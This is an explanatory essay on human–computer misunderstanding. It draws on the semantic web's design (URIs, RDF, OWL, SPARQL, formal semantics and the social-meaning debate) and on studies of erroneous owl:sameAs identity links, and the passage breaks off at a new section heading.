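# Why people and computers misunderstand each other, with the semantic web as a case

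## How people convey meaning and what a computer receives

People and computers misunderstand each other largely because they work from different information. A person who asks for something relies on the setting, on what the listener already knows, and on the chance to correct a misunderstanding. A computer works on a representation, the symbols or numbers inside it that stand for something outside it. Anything the person meant that is missing from the representation has no effect on what the computer does. Linguists, psychologists and computer scientists have studied this difference, mostly in separate literatures.

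The semantic web was an attempt to close the gap by having people publish web content in formal languages, so that programs could combine it and reason over it. *The Semantic Web* (Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila, 2001), an article in *Scientific American*, introduced the idea with a story about a brother and sister, Pete and Lucy, whose mother needs to see a specialist and then have a course of physiotherapy. Lucy phones Pete from the doctor's office and tells him the sessions will be "biweekly or something," and he agrees to share the driving.

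Lucy hands the planning to her agent, software that carries out a multi-step task for a person and chooses its own actions. The agent fetches the treatment details from the doctor's agent and looks up providers. It keeps those that are covered by the mother's insurance, within 20 miles of her home, and rated excellent or very good by trusted services. Then it tries to match open appointments with the siblings' calendars. A few minutes later it presents a plan, but Pete dislikes it because University Hospital is across town from his mother's home and he would be driving back in the middle of rush hour. He has his own agent repeat the search with stricter preferences about place and time, and it finds a much closer clinic with earlier appointments.

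### Words, intent and representation

The first search worked correctly. The hospital passed the tests the agent applied, including the one for distance. But the 20-mile limit was only a stand-in for "not too much trouble to get to", and a drive across town at five o'clock is a lot more trouble than the same drive at ten. Nobody had mentioned rush hour, and Pete may not have thought about it until he saw the plan.

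The words in this story are whatever Lucy told her agent. The intent is for her and Pete's mother to get treatment at a good clinic without seriously disrupting anyone's week. The representation consists of a treatment, a list of providers, a radius, ratings and two calendars. The agent searched the representation competently, but its plan still did not fulfil the intent.

The same split can occur within a single word. "Biweekly" can mean twice a week or once every two weeks, and "or something" suggests that Lucy wasn't sure which. Her agent never has to settle the question, because it gets the prescription from the doctor's agent, presumably with the frequency already in a usable form. This fits what Berners-Lee and colleagues proposed. A caption in their article describes machines that would comprehend "semantic documents and data, not human speech and writings," so somebody else would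 have to turn the speech into data.

### How people get from words to intent

People handle loose wording like Lucy's all day, relying heavily on context. "Here" refers to a different place for each speaker, and a listener who can see the speaker rarely has to ask which. Relying on context takes little effort, but it sometimes fails. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) retells a recorded conversation in which a mother asks her daughter Claire to "switch that off". The mother means the television, but Claire thinks she means the oven alarm, and the mother corrects her in her next turn.

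Listeners also infer things that the speaker never put into words. In his classic 1975 account, the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate by following four maxims: give as much information as the listener needs, be truthful, be relevant, and be clear. Suppose someone answers a lunch invitation with "I've got a class at noon." Taken literally, this doesn't answer the invitation. The listener assumes that it is relevant, notices that a class at noon rules out lunch at noon, and concludes that the answer is no. A program that filed the reply as a calendar entry would record the class correctly but miss the refusal. People can miss it too, as in Abbaschian's version of the example, where the listener takes the sentence literally and thinks the invitation is still open.

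Another problem is that categories have fuzzy edges. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch argued from experiments in the 1970s that everyday categories have better and worse members. People treat a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. Similarly, how "nearby" a place seems varies gradually with distance, traffic and the driver's mood. But the agent defines "nearby" as within 20 miles, so it accepts a clinic 19.9 miles away and rejects one at 20.1.

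The boundaries of a word's meaning also differ from person to person. Piantadosi and Kidd, with colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, collected similarity ratings and feature judgements for words in two domains and grouped the answers statistically. They estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty distinguishable variants of meaning in the population. The number depends on the clustering and the estimator, so it is best read as "many". They also found that people are unaware of the variation, which is perhaps more important for conversation.

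### Two people rarely pick the same word

If meanings vary this much, one would expect names to vary too. In the 1980s this was a practical nuisance, because a user had to type the right word to get a computer to do anything. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) measured how often the right word would occur to people, using terms that people chose spontaneously in five domains related to computer applications. Durusau's (2010) blog post *Are You Designing a 10% Solution?* lists the materials behind the same team's 1983 report: verbs for text-editing operations, descriptions of common objects (as in the party game Password), category names for swap-and-sale listings, and main-course recipes.

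In every domain, two people favoured the same term less than 20% of the time. *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) gives the range for commands as 7% to 18%. Someone who wants to get rid of a file might try "remove", "delete", "erase", "kill", "omit", "destroy" or "trash". According to Furnas and colleagues, a designer who builds a system around one favourite word should therefore expect 80% to 90% of first attempts to fail in many common situations.

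Accepting synonyms for each command helps. Durusau (2010), in *Topic Maps and the "Vocabulary Problem"*, quotes the 1987 paper's claim that rich lists of alternative names, weighted by probability, can improve success rates by a factor of three to five. But Brennan reports from the same experiments that even with 20 synonyms for a command, the chance of a match was only about 80%. And in an application with just 25 commands, two people who chose the same word meant the same command by it only 15% of the time. A longer list of synonyms therefore means that the system fails to recognise fewer words but misinterprets more of them. Users see an error message when the system doesn't recognise a word, but when it maps the word to the wrong command, it carries out that command.

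*Natural command names and initial learning* reports two studies which suggest that better-chosen command names would not solve the problem. In the first, typists who had never used a computer wrote instructions to "someone else" for correcting a sample text. Their wording varied a great deal. Both their wording and their underlying ideas of the editing operations matched some computerised editors poorly. In the second, other beginners spent two hours learning small text editors, and it made little difference whether the command names were ones that the first group had used often. People can evidently learn a machine's words in an afternoon, but a mismatch in concepts looks harder to fix by renaming commands.

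*Why do objects have many names?* (2024) argues that a loose mapping between things and words is a good solution for communication. A speaker who can call the same shade "purple" or "magenta" can pick whichever word the situation needs. In Brennan's example, "the dog" is enough to identify an Irish setter beside a bicycle and a hammer, but the speaker needs "the Irish setter" if there's also a beagle in the picture.

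### Common ground and repair

People can settle on a word as they talk, which the command systems of 1987 couldn't do. They rely on what Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan in 1991 called common ground, the knowledge that the parties to a conversation share and know they share. On their account, people try to understand each contribution well enough for the purpose at hand, rather than completely, and signal that they have with nods, "yeah"s and questions.

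Brennan's experiments with Clark show how common ground affects the choice of words. Pairs of people who couldn't see each other had to talk to arrange identical sets of picture cards in the same order. The first set had only one shoe, one dog, one car and one fish. The experimenters then added more of each, so "the fish" was no longer enough and pairs came up with names like "the rainbow fish". When the original set came back, speakers reused the longer name 46% to 52% of the time, under strict scoring and with about 11 references to other objects in between, so they weren't simply choosing the shortest name that worked. They were more likely to drop the longer name when the experimenters swapped in a new partner, because the agreement to use it belonged to the original pair. Across different conversations, the chance that people would choose the same name for the same common object was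 only about 10%.

When people don't share enough common ground, they rely on repair, which means noticing and correcting a misunderstanding during the exchange. The mother's correction about the television was a repair. Abbaschian cites a survey of twelve languages in which people started a repair about every 1.4 minutes. This suggests that conversation works less because people understand each other the first time than because they can easily correct misunderstandings.

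Even so, people sometimes misunderstand what a speaker means. In one experiment that Abbaschian describes, a director asks a participant to move "the tape". Both can see a cassette tape. The participant can also see a roll of adhesive tape in a slot whose back visibly blocks the director's view, so the director can't mean the roll. A substantial share of participants reached for it anyway, because they didn't use what they knew about the director's view in time.

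### Where an exchange can go wrong

Abbaschian's paper, which appeared in August 2026, pulls together nine fields that seldom cite one another, from communication engineering to conversation analysis. He defines a misunderstanding as a divergence between the meaning a speaker sought to communicate and the meaning the listener reconstructed. Write $M$ for the intended meaning, $\hat{M}$ for the reconstructed one and $d$ for a measure of how far apart they are. The divergence counts when

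$$d(M, \hat{M}) \geq \tau$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the point at which the listener would act differently, commit to something different or draw a different conclusion, whether or not anybody notices. Disagreement doesn't count as misunderstanding, since a person can fully understand a request and still refuse it.

He then treats listening as inference. The listener receives a signal $Y$ and weighs each candidate meaning $m$ by

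$$p(m \mid Y, K, c) \propto p(Y \mid m, K, c)\, p(m \mid K, c)$$

where $K$ is what the listener knows and assumes and $c$ is the rest of the context. The right-hand side multiplies how well the signal fits a given meaning by how plausible that meaning was beforehand. Two listeners can receive the same words perfectly and still come away with different meanings, because their $K$ differs. For a computer, $K$ has to come from its representation, and Lucy's agent had nothing there about Pete's feelings on traffic. Abbaschian adds that a listener should weigh the cost of being wrong as well as the odds, so the most probable reading isn't always the right one to act on.

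The paper places eleven mechanisms of failure at eight stages. The table lists the stages in order, with examples mostly from the nine cases Abbaschian analyses.

| Stage | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the meaning | The speaker hasn't settled what they want | A manager asks a colleague to "look into" an account, then can't say what was needed |
| Judging what is shared | The speaker assumes knowledge that the listener lacks, or either party ignores the other's viewpoint | A clinician who suspects bleeding mentions "some abdominal discomfort"; a colleague hears routine pain |
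| Wording | The phrase allows two readings | A pilot reports being "at takeoff" |
| Medium | The channel loses or alters cues | Text strips out the tone of a hurried reply |
| Fixing reference and assumptions | The parties pick out different things, or a sentence assumes something the listener doesn't accept | "Switch that off" |
| Inferring the point | The listener misses what the speaker implied, or mistakes a refusal for a request | "I've got a class at noon" |
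| Reading the relationship | The listener blames character for a communication problem | A colleague takes a short reply as contempt |
| Recovery | Nobody checks | The two clinicians part without comparing notes |

Eight of the eleven mechanisms mainly create a divergence. Distortion by the medium and blaming the other person's character mainly make an existing one worse. The last, failure of repair, affects whether anyone notices the divergence. The worst case in the paper combines a divergence, distortion by the medium and failure of repair. In fog at Tenerife on 27 March 1977, the first officer of a departing aircraft radioed that it was now at takeoff, meaning that it had begun its run. The controller thought it was waiting at the takeoff position. Fog and the use of radio ruled out any visual check, and the exchange that followed didn't reveal how the controller had understood the message.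 The aircraft hit another on the runway, and 583 people died.

The taxonomy is weaker as evidence than its formal presentation suggests. Five of the nine cases are invented illustrations and a sixth is a stylised vignette, and Abbaschian says that the cases don't validate the taxonomy. Validation would require independent coders to apply it to the same material and report how often they agree. He rates ten of the eleven mechanisms as having high support, but the rating reflects how many research traditions support a mechanism and with what kinds of evidence, not how common the mechanism is. The taxonomy is probably most useful as a list of mechanisms to look for.

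Pete's rush hour seems to belong at the second stage. His preference was clear enough, since unlike the manager in the table, he could say what he wanted as soon as he saw the wrong thing. The plan went wrong because the siblings didn't mention something that another member of the family might well have guessed. It caused no harm because the agent showed Pete the plan before acting on it, so he could correct it.

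### Machines reading people, people reading machines

In the second half of Lucy and Pete's story, the people receive the message instead of the computer. The new plan comes with a warning that the insurance company's list doesn't include the clinic under physical therapists, followed by the agent's assurance: "Service type and insurance plan status securely verified by other means." Lucy accepts, and Pete mutters that he doesn't want the details. Later that night, he has his agent explain how it found the clinic.

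When they approved the plan, both relied on a mental model, a working idea of what the machine knows, can do and will do next. If their model was wrong, the family might have faced a bill that the insurer wouldn't pay. People's misunderstanding of computers gets less attention than computers' misunderstanding of people, though Lucy Suchman's 1987 study of people struggling with a photocopier is a classic case.

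People adapt to machines, often more than they need to. In two experiments by Brennan and colleagues, people questioned what they believed was a database program, but the experimenters simulated its replies. Someone might ask what college Aida attends and get an answer about the "school" she attends, which showed that the system had understood "college". Even so, at the next opportunity people switched to the system's word 37% of the time when typing and 58% when speaking. If the system asked whether by "college" they meant "school", the figures rose to 94% for typing and 88% for speaking. This resembles the way two people converge on the same words, but the reason may differ. Brennan mentions a proposal that people adopt a system's terms to avoid errors, because they expect it to be inflexible.

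People also make fewer attempts to fix misunderstandings when they talk to a computer. Abbaschian reports a 2016 experiment by Corti and Gillespie in which people talked with a conversational program either through a text interface or through a human who spoke the program's words aloud. They made fewer of these attempts, called repairs, over text, and fewer still when they knew that a program had produced the words. If this holds generally, computers get the fewest corrections even though they share the least background with the people talking to them.

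### Two ways to give a machine meanings

Engineers have taken two main routes to a better representation. One is to have the machine learn from text. Three of the four people behind the 1987 vocabulary experiments took this route soon afterwards. *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis* (Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues, 1990) starts with a large table of which terms occur in which documents, then uses singular-value decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra, to reduce it to about 100 underlying factors. Terms that appear alongside similar words end up with similar positions on those factors. A search for "car" can then find a document that uses "automobile" and never "car", even though nobody has specified that the two are related. Today's language models are neural networks that also learn from text, by being trained to predict it, on a far larger scale.

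This deals with the vocabulary problem by allowing varied wording, but the result is a set of numerical positions, with no definition that a person could look up and dispute.

Berners-Lee and colleagues proposed having people write the meaning down. Publishers would state facts in a common format called RDF and define their terms in files called ontologies. Every concept would have its own identifier, which would show programs which sense of a word the publisher meant. "The computer doesn't truly 'understand' any of this information," they wrote, but it could now manipulate the terms in ways that people would find useful. The approach also required someone to do the writing. At the physiotherapy clinic in their article, the office manager, who "never took Comp Sci 101," does it with off-the-shelf software.

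## How the semantic web wrote meaning down for machines

Artificial intelligence researchers were writing knowledge down for computers long before the web. According to Berners-Lee and colleagues, most of these systems were centralised and required every user to accept the same definition of "parent" or "vehicle". Each system also had its own rules of inference. A genealogy program might contain the rule that the wife of an uncle is an aunt, but other programs usually couldn't use that rule, even if they could import the family trees. The semantic web's designers wanted this kind of reasoning without a central authority, so that anyone could add facts, definitions and rules.

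The design is a stack of layers, each using the ones below it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's standards body, later standardised most of them.

### Names and statements

The bottom layer consists of names. A URI is a web-style identifier that gives a thing or a relation a globally unique name. The thing might be a clinic, a person, or a concept such as "postal address", and the relation might be "is a sister of". Programs treat two URIs as the same name only if they match character by character. Many URIs work as web addresses, so a program can try to fetch a description of an unfamiliar one from that address. Newer specifications use the term IRI for these names, which can contain characters from all the world's scripts.

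The next layer, RDF, combines names and values into statements. Each statement is a triple of subject, predicate and object, much like a short sentence. The predicate is always a URI. The subject is either a URI or a blank node, which stands for something with no name of its own. The object can be a URI, a blank node or a literal, which is a value such as a number or a date. A literal can have a datatype that specifies how programs should read it. For example, under the standard datatype for true and false, "1" and "true" both stand for true.

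More complicated facts have to be split into several triples. W3C's *Resource Description Framework (RDF)* (2003) gives the example of a database row that holds a street, a city, a state and a postcode. The row becomes a blank node, and each cell becomes a triple about that node. A set of triples is called a graph. Anyone who asserts a graph claims that all its triples are true, and RDF has no way to express "or" or "not".

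### The clowns and the post office boxes

Berners-Lee and colleagues explain the need for URIs with a story. A firm hires a clown service to deliver balloons to its customers on their birthdays, and the service copies the addresses from the firm's database. But the firm's "address" field holds billing addresses, many of which are post office boxes, so the clowns end up entertaining postal workers.

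Suppose that one customer is called Rosa and that her bills go to box 118. The copied record amounts to this:

```
rosa   address   box118
```

The clown service's program looks up "address" to find out where to send a clown, so it sends one to the post office. If both companies use URIs, each has its own name for the relation it has in mind. A prefix such as `firm:` abbreviates the first part of a URI, and Rosa's record becomes:

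```
firm:rosa   firm:billingAddress   firm:box118
```

The clown service's program looks for triples with the predicate `clown:visitAddress`. It finds none about Rosa, so no clown goes to the post office.

The two URIs prevent the error by preventing any match, so no clown goes to Rosa's house either. Berners-Lee and colleagues call the problem only "partially solved" at this point, since the program still has to discover that the two kinds of address are related. They suggest a conversion service that takes a list of postal addresses, removes post office boxes and other unsuitable entries, and returns a list of physical addresses. This would work for a customer called Ben whose bills go to his home at 12 Elm Street. If that address is his accountant's office, the service would still return it and the balloons would go to the wrong place.

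### What a reasoner does with an ontology

To link terms from different publishers, someone has to write an ontology that sets out classes, relations and the rules connecting them. A program called a reasoner then infers further triples from the data and the ontology. In one example from the 2001 article, a rule gives every address the state that belongs to its city code. A program can use this rule to work out that an address at Cornell University, which is in Ithaca, is in New York State.

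RDF Schema is the simpler of the two main ontology languages. It can describe one class as a subclass of another and specify what kinds of thing a relation connects. The clown service might specify that the object of `clown:visitAddress` is always a venue. If someone then enters a post office box, the reasoner infers that the box is a venue. It doesn't reject the entry, as programmers who are used to databases may expect. A separate language, SHACL, is used to check data for mistakes of this kind.

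Scherp, Groener and colleagues (2024) point out in *Semantic Web* that RDF Schema is too limited for merging data from different sources. The Web Ontology Language, OWL, lets people write that two classes or relations are equivalent, that two classes share no members, or that a relation allows only a certain number of values. OWL grew out of description logic, a family of logics for defining concepts. In the 1990s, systems based on description logic could handle a few hundred concepts at most. Better algorithms and faster computers have since made it practical to reason over very large ontologies, such as the clinical terminology SNOMED CT.

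Equivalence statements are useful when one publisher writes "zip code" and another writes "postal code". They're also how the clowns can get back to the post office. Suppose an employee of the clown service looks through some of the firm's records, sees only people who have their bills sent home, and adds one line to the ontology:

```
firm:billingAddress   owl:equivalentProperty   clown:visitAddress
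```

From this line and Rosa's record, the reasoner derives:

```
firm:rosa   clown:visitAddress   firm:box118
```

It does the same for every other customer with a billing address. Equivalence also works in the opposite direction, so if someone has booked a clown for a party at the village hall, the village hall becomes that person's billing address.

The reasoner worked correctly, because each new triple follows from the statements people gave it. People made the mistake, and the software applied it to the whole customer list. If somebody had also recorded that box 118 is a post office box and that no post office box is a venue, the reasoner would have found a contradiction. But that person would have had to anticipate the problem, and a contradiction shows only that at least one statement is false, not which one.

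OWL can also draw a new conclusion from what looks like bad data. Suppose the ontology allows each customer only one billing address, and two files give different URIs for Rosa's. A typical database would report an error, but an OWL reasoner infers that both URIs name the same address, because OWL doesn't assume that different names stand for different things.

### Asking questions

SPARQL is the query language for RDF. A query is a pattern made of triples in which variables, marked with a question mark, replace some of the parts. The program matches the pattern against a graph and returns whatever fits. The clown service could get its delivery list like this:

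```
SELECT ?customer ?place
WHERE { ?customer clown:visitAddress ?place . }
```

Rosa isn't in the results before the mistaken equivalence. Afterwards, she is listed with box 118 if the program queries the derived triples as well as the original ones.

Queries become more useful when they join several sources. Scherp and colleagues give the example of finding which radio stations play songs by Swedish artists. The BBC's playlists give an identifier for each artist. Those identifiers link to MusicBrainz, a music database that lists the members of each band, and from there to biographies drawn from Wikipedia. SPARQL 1.1 can send parts of one query to different sites and combine the results, so no single site needs to hold the whole answer.

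### Reasons to believe an answer

The upper layers were supposed to help people and programs decide what to trust. In the 2001 article, someone is looking for a Ms. Cook they met at a trade conference, and an online service places her in Johannesburg. The person is surprised, so their computer requests a proof. The service sends back the steps of its reasoning in a shared logical language, and the computer checks them. Digital signatures separately verify who published a statement. If a message tells an accounting program that its owner owes money to a retailer, a signature can show whether the message came from the retailer or was forged.

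Neither would have stopped the clowns, because the proof that Rosa's visiting address is box 118 is valid, and both companies could sign their data with genuine keys. But a proof would help if a person read it, because the equivalence statement would be one of its steps.

| Layer | Takes in | Puts out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| URIs | Something a person wants to name | A globally unique name | Internet standard |
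| RDF | Names and values | Triples, which form a graph | W3C standard |
| RDF Schema | Triples and a hierarchy of classes | Triples that follow from them | W3C standard |
| OWL | Triples and a richer ontology | More derived triples, or a contradiction | W3C standard |
| Rules | Rules from one reasoner | The same rules in a form another can use | W3C standard (Rule Interchange Format) |
| SPARQL | A graph and a pattern | Everything that matches | W3C standard |
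| Proof | An answer | The steps that led to it | No general standard |
| Signatures | Statements and a secret key | Evidence of who published them | Partly standardised, through Verifiable Credentials |

Work on RDF continues. Lassila (2026), who co-wrote the 2001 article, told the W3C working group in April 2026 that after more than three years of work, its first two specifications for RDF 1.2 had become Candidate Recommendations, a late stage on the way to a standard. The main addition lets a triple be the object of another triple, so a publisher can record that Bob claims Alice's family name is Liddell without claiming it themselves.

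### What makes a triple true

Behind the layers is a mathematical account of what triples mean. It starts with an interpretation, which is one possible way of connecting the names to things. An interpretation $I$ assigns a thing to every URI, and assigns a set of ordered pairs to every relation. Write $I(s)$ for the thing named by $s$, and $R_I(p)$ for the pairs that belong to the relation named by $p$. The triple $(s, p, o)$ is true in $I$ when

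$$(I(s), I(o)) \in R_I(p)$$

A graph is true in an interpretation $I$ when all of its triples are true in $I$. One graph entails another if the second is true in every interpretation that makes the first true. W3C (2003) published this semantics with inference rules for RDF and RDF Schema. W3C describes the rules as complete, meaning they can derive everything that follows under the semantics.

In the clown example, the equivalence statement is true only in interpretations where `firm:billingAddress` and `clown:visitAddress` contain exactly the same pairs. If Rosa's record is also true, the pair of Rosa and box 118 is in the first relation, so it must be in the second. The conclusion is therefore true in every interpretation that makes both premises true. The real world isn't one of these interpretations, because the two relations differ there.

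The same definition explains the open-world assumption, the rule that a missing statement counts as unknown. The clowns bring balloons, so latex allergies matter. Suppose the data includes a triple about Ben's latex allergy and nothing about Rosa's allergies. A conventional database program would conclude that Rosa isn't allergic to latex. Under RDF's semantics the answer is unknown, because the data is true in some interpretations where she has the allergy and in others where she doesn't.

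W3C's 2003 draft of the RDF specification bases this on the scale of the web. Anyone can make statements about anything, so a program can't assume that it has all of them. Treating missing information as unknown is safer for Rosa, but it's easy to stop doing so in practice. A yes/no query in SPARQL returns "false" when it finds no matching triple, and a programmer who reads this as "not allergic" is again treating missing information as a no. The firm also can't solve the problem by recording in plain RDF that Rosa has no allergy, because RDF has no negation. It would need OWL for that.

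### Swapping what the names stand for

Entailment depends only on which triples are true together in which interpretations. This leaves open what the names stand for, as a small example shows. Anna is 52 and employs Ben, who is 31:

```
ex:anna   ex:employs   ex:ben
ex:anna   ex:age       52
ex:ben    ex:age       31
```

Now exchange the two people wherever they occur in the interpretation, and leave the numbers alone.

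| Name | Intended interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| `ex:anna` | Anna | Ben |
| `ex:ben` | Ben | Anna |
| `ex:employs` | (Anna, Ben) | (Ben, Anna) |
| `ex:age` | (Anna, 52), (Ben, 31) | (Ben, 52), (Anna, 31) |

All three triples are still true in the swapped interpretation. The first is now about the pair (Ben, Anna), which belongs to the relation that `ex:employs` now names, the one we would call "works for". `ex:age` now names an odd relation between each person and the other person's age.

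The trick works for a graph of any size. Let $\pi$ be any rule that exchanges things with one another and leaves literal values fixed. Build a new interpretation $J$ by setting $J(x) = \pi(I(x))$ for every name $x$ of a thing, and by replacing every pair $(a, b)$ in every relation with $(\pi(a), \pi(b))$. Then

$$(I(s), I(o)) \in R_I(p) \iff (J(s), J(o)) \in R_J(p)$$

so exactly the same triples are true in $I$ and $J$. More data doesn't help. If the firm adds Anna's passport number, the number stays fixed, but the relation between people and passport numbers gets swapped along with everything else. Nor does an OWL ontology, because its statements are about how classes and relations overlap and how many members they have, and the swap changes none of this. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the same argument about theories in general in 1981.

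People know not to read `ex:age` as the other person's age because they recognise the English word "age" and know Anna, but none of that knowledge is in the triples. More ordinary ambiguities remain for the same reason. If all of a firm's customers have their bills sent home, every triple fits both "where we send the bills" and "where the customer lives". The data can't show which one the firm meant until a customer has bills sent somewhere else, such as a post office box.

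A reasoner gives the same results whichever interpretation is intended, but a clown who has to find Rosa's front door needs to know which one is. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026) specifies what a few special identifiers stand for, such as those for datatypes, and leaves the rest to other specifications and conventions.

### The dispute over social meaning

W3C's *Resource Description Framework (RDF)* (2002), a December editors' draft from its RDF working group, gave every graph a formal meaning and a social meaning. The formal meaning determines which conclusions follow from the graph, while the social meaning covers what the graph means to people and how it interacts with institutions such as the law. The draft also made publishers responsible for what software could infer from their statements: "Human publishers of RDF content commit themselves to the mechanically-inferred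 social obligations."

In the draft's example, one website defines a class called Clown, with a comment describing its members as foolish people whom nobody should take seriously. A second site makes Comic a subclass of Clown, and a third states that John Smith is a Comic. Together, these statements entail that John Smith is a Clown. According to the draft, the third site's publishers have insulted him, even though their own file never uses the word "clown".

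Several people objected. Patel-Schneider (2003) called the issue a "fatal flaw" in the specification and asked whether social meaning had any bearing on what an RDF application should do. Klyne (2003), one of the draft's two editors, thought applications didn't need to be aware of it. Patel-Schneider thought they would have to be, to avoid legal problems. In a comment called *Social Meaning in Concepts and Abstract Syntax*, Bijan Parsia argued for removing the section because either it specified nothing and programmers could ignore it, or it was dangerously underspecified. McBride (2003), the series editor, suggested avoiding the word "meaning" and talking instead about the behaviour of machines and the behaviour of societies.

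Berners-Lee (2003) wrote in February that the web works because everyone who uses it implicitly agrees to a small set of shared specifications, and he thought these had to cover what documents mean. Pat Hayes, the logician who edited RDF's formal semantics, asked him how a URI could identify a car. Berners-Lee (2003) answered that a URI identifies a car as long as everyone uses it consistently for that car. In practice, he added, an RDF page would describe something of type Car, typically with a country code and a plate number.

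The swapping argument shows that the plate number can't identify the car by itself, since it's just another literal. It works because people can walk up to the car and read the plate. Consistent use is the stronger part of the answer, but it is something people do, and a data format can't enforce it.

The working group struck out the discussion of social meaning. In its September 2003 draft, it attributed the change to comments on the previous version and feedback from a W3C plenary meeting. By then Berners-Lee had passed the question to W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which deals with the web's overall design. In *New issue*, Berners-Lee (2003) set out the position he wanted that group to write up. He held that each URI has a single meaning, and that its owner's statements about that meaning are authoritative. Other people can't change the meaning by misusing the URI, however consistently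 they do it, and anyone who uses a URI in RDF commits themselves to its ontology.

Hayes (2003) replied that these were "IMPOSSIBLE architectural requirements". He argued that even the addition sign has no single meaning, and that what a name denotes varies between interpretations whether or not there is a definitive ontology. He thought Berners-Lee was confusing meaning with intended meaning, which was "more a matter for courts and priests to decide."

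Hayes was right about the logic, as the swapping example shows. But Berners-Lee's rules make more sense as a convention among people. Each domain name has an owner, so the rules at least determine whose definition should count when publishers disagree. That leaves open whether a program should apply the convention automatically, and W3C Wiki's *SocialMeaning* describes the community as "deeply divided" on this. Some people saw no problem, some thought existing specifications had already solved it, and others thought nobody could solve it. Daniel Weitzner, who contributed a section to the page, wanted to follow Wittgenstein and treat the meaning of a graph as its use on the web.

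The wiki includes a test case where the positions lead to different results. A document describes an animal as both a dog and a red wolf, using identifiers from a biology ontology. A statement published at the ontology's own address places the two in species with no members in common. If using an identifier commits an author to the definitions published with it, the document contradicts itself. Otherwise, the document is consistent, and only someone who chooses to add the ontology could find a contradiction. Even then, RDF 1.2 doesn't require software that has loaded both files to detect it.

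## Why written definitions did not settle identity, context and disagreement

No central office assigns URIs, so publishers who describe the same thing often give it different names. OWL's `owl:sameAs` relation links those names, and programs depend on it to combine separately built datasets. Raad, Beek and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Erroneous Identity Links on the Web Using Network Metrics*, collected more than half a billion of these links. Taken literally, the links imply that Dublin, Coca-Cola and Albert Einstein are the same thing.

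### One link merges two descriptions

The triple `x owl:sameAs y` is true only if both names stand for one thing, so whatever holds of x must also hold of y. For every relation $p$ and every $z$:

$$\text{sameAs}(x, y) \wedge p(x, z) \Rightarrow p(y, z)$$

The relation works in both directions, and if x is the same as y and y is the same as z, then x is the same as z.

People often mean something looser by "the same". *Knowledge Graph Completion Part 3*, a set of lecture slides by Saïs, Pernelle and Symeonidou, gives the example of two medicines that contain the same substance but have different makers and prices. A pharmacist looking for substitutes might reasonably link them as the same. A reasoner then gives each medicine the other's price and manufacturer. If the ontology allows only one manufacturer per medicine, the reasoner also infers that the two companies are one company, just as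 it would merge Rosa's two billing addresses. If the ontology allows only one price, the reasoner finds a contradiction, because two different numbers can't be names for the same number.

Other links are plain mistakes. The slides mention links from songs to albums with the same title, and one from a blues musician called Jimmy Carter to the US president.

One wrong link between a group of $m$ already linked names and another group of $n$ makes $m \times n$ pairs of names equivalent. In the data that Raad and colleagues used, Barack Obama's group has 440 names. Two wrong links joined 78 of them, mostly names for his presidency and administration, to the other 362, which mostly refer to the man. Those two links made about 28,000 pairs equivalent.

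### How often the links are wrong

In *When owl:sameAs Isn't the Same* (2010), Halpin, Hayes and colleagues checked a random sample of 250 links. Saïs and colleagues report that 37% were wrong, but their slides don't explain who judged the links or by what rules, so it's hard to compare this figure with later ones.

Raad and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, with 28 billion triples from a 2015 crawl. These included 558.9 million sameAs links, which sorted about 180 million names into some 49 million groups. The team looked for errors using only the pattern of links. Names for the same thing tend to have many links among themselves, so an algorithm split each group into densely linked clusters. Every link then got a score for how suspicious it looked. For a link between clusters $C_i$ and $C_j$, the score is

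$$\text{err} = \frac{1}{w}\left(1 - \frac{W}{2\,|C_i|\,|C_j|}\right)$$

Here $|C_i|$ is the number of names in the cluster, $w$ is 2 if publishers stated the link in both directions and 1 if in only one, and $W$ is the total of $w$ over all links between the two clusters. The two wrong links in Obama's group run one way between clusters of 162 and 78 names, so their score is 1 − 2/25,272, or about 0.9999. A similar formula covers links inside a cluster.

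To test the scores, four members of the team judged 50 links each. The 200 links included 40 from each fifth of the scale. The judges read the descriptions attached to both names without knowing the link's score, and had to justify each verdict.

| Score | Same thing | Different things | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 35 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 22 | 0 | 18 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 18 | 3 | 19 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 7 | 2 | 31 |
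| 0.8–1 | 15 | 7 | 18 |

Of the 109 links that the judges could decide, 12 were wrong, or 11%. This is probably higher than the rate for the web as a whole, because the sample contains as many suspicious links as safe ones, while about 73% of all links score below 0.4. Weighting each score band by its share of all links gives a rate between 4% and 9%. That is a rough estimate from a small sample, but even 4% would be more than 20 million wrong links.

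The judges knew English and could recognise famous names, but they couldn't decide on 91 of the 200 links because the data didn't describe both things well enough. A reasoner would merge all 91 pairs anyway.

The largest group contained 177,794 names, including ones for Bolivia, Dublin, Coca-Cola and Albert Einstein. The algorithm split it into 930 clusters. One cluster of 242 names was mostly about Dublin and included the city's Irish name and an Old Norse one. But it also contained names for Dublin's weather and visitor information, so even a tidy-looking cluster mixes up things that are only related. The team checked 20 links with scores close to 1 from the largest group. They could judge 17 of them, and 15 of those links were wrong.

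The method is good at finding gross errors. The team added 780 false links, one at a time, between 40 terms known to be different, and a cut-off of 0.99 caught 93% of the links. Most of those terms came from unrelated groups, though, and a link between the two medicines would probably be harder to catch. Correct links can also get high error scores, such as about 0.9 in one of Obama's clusters, where a single name connects to the 161 others.

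Another response is to stop using `owl:sameAs` for weaker relationships. Halpin's team proposed a hierarchy of 13 relations for different kinds of similarity, and other vocabularies offer relations such as "nearly the same as". Programs can draw fewer conclusions from these relations, which makes them safer but less useful. A more precise option is to state which properties two things must share to count as the same. Saïs and colleagues describe a program called DECIDE that identifies these properties automatically. On 1,187 mixtures in a scientific dataset, it found 2,232 distinct contexts in which two mixtures could be identical. Anyone using such links still has to know which context matters for the job.

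### A page or the thing it describes

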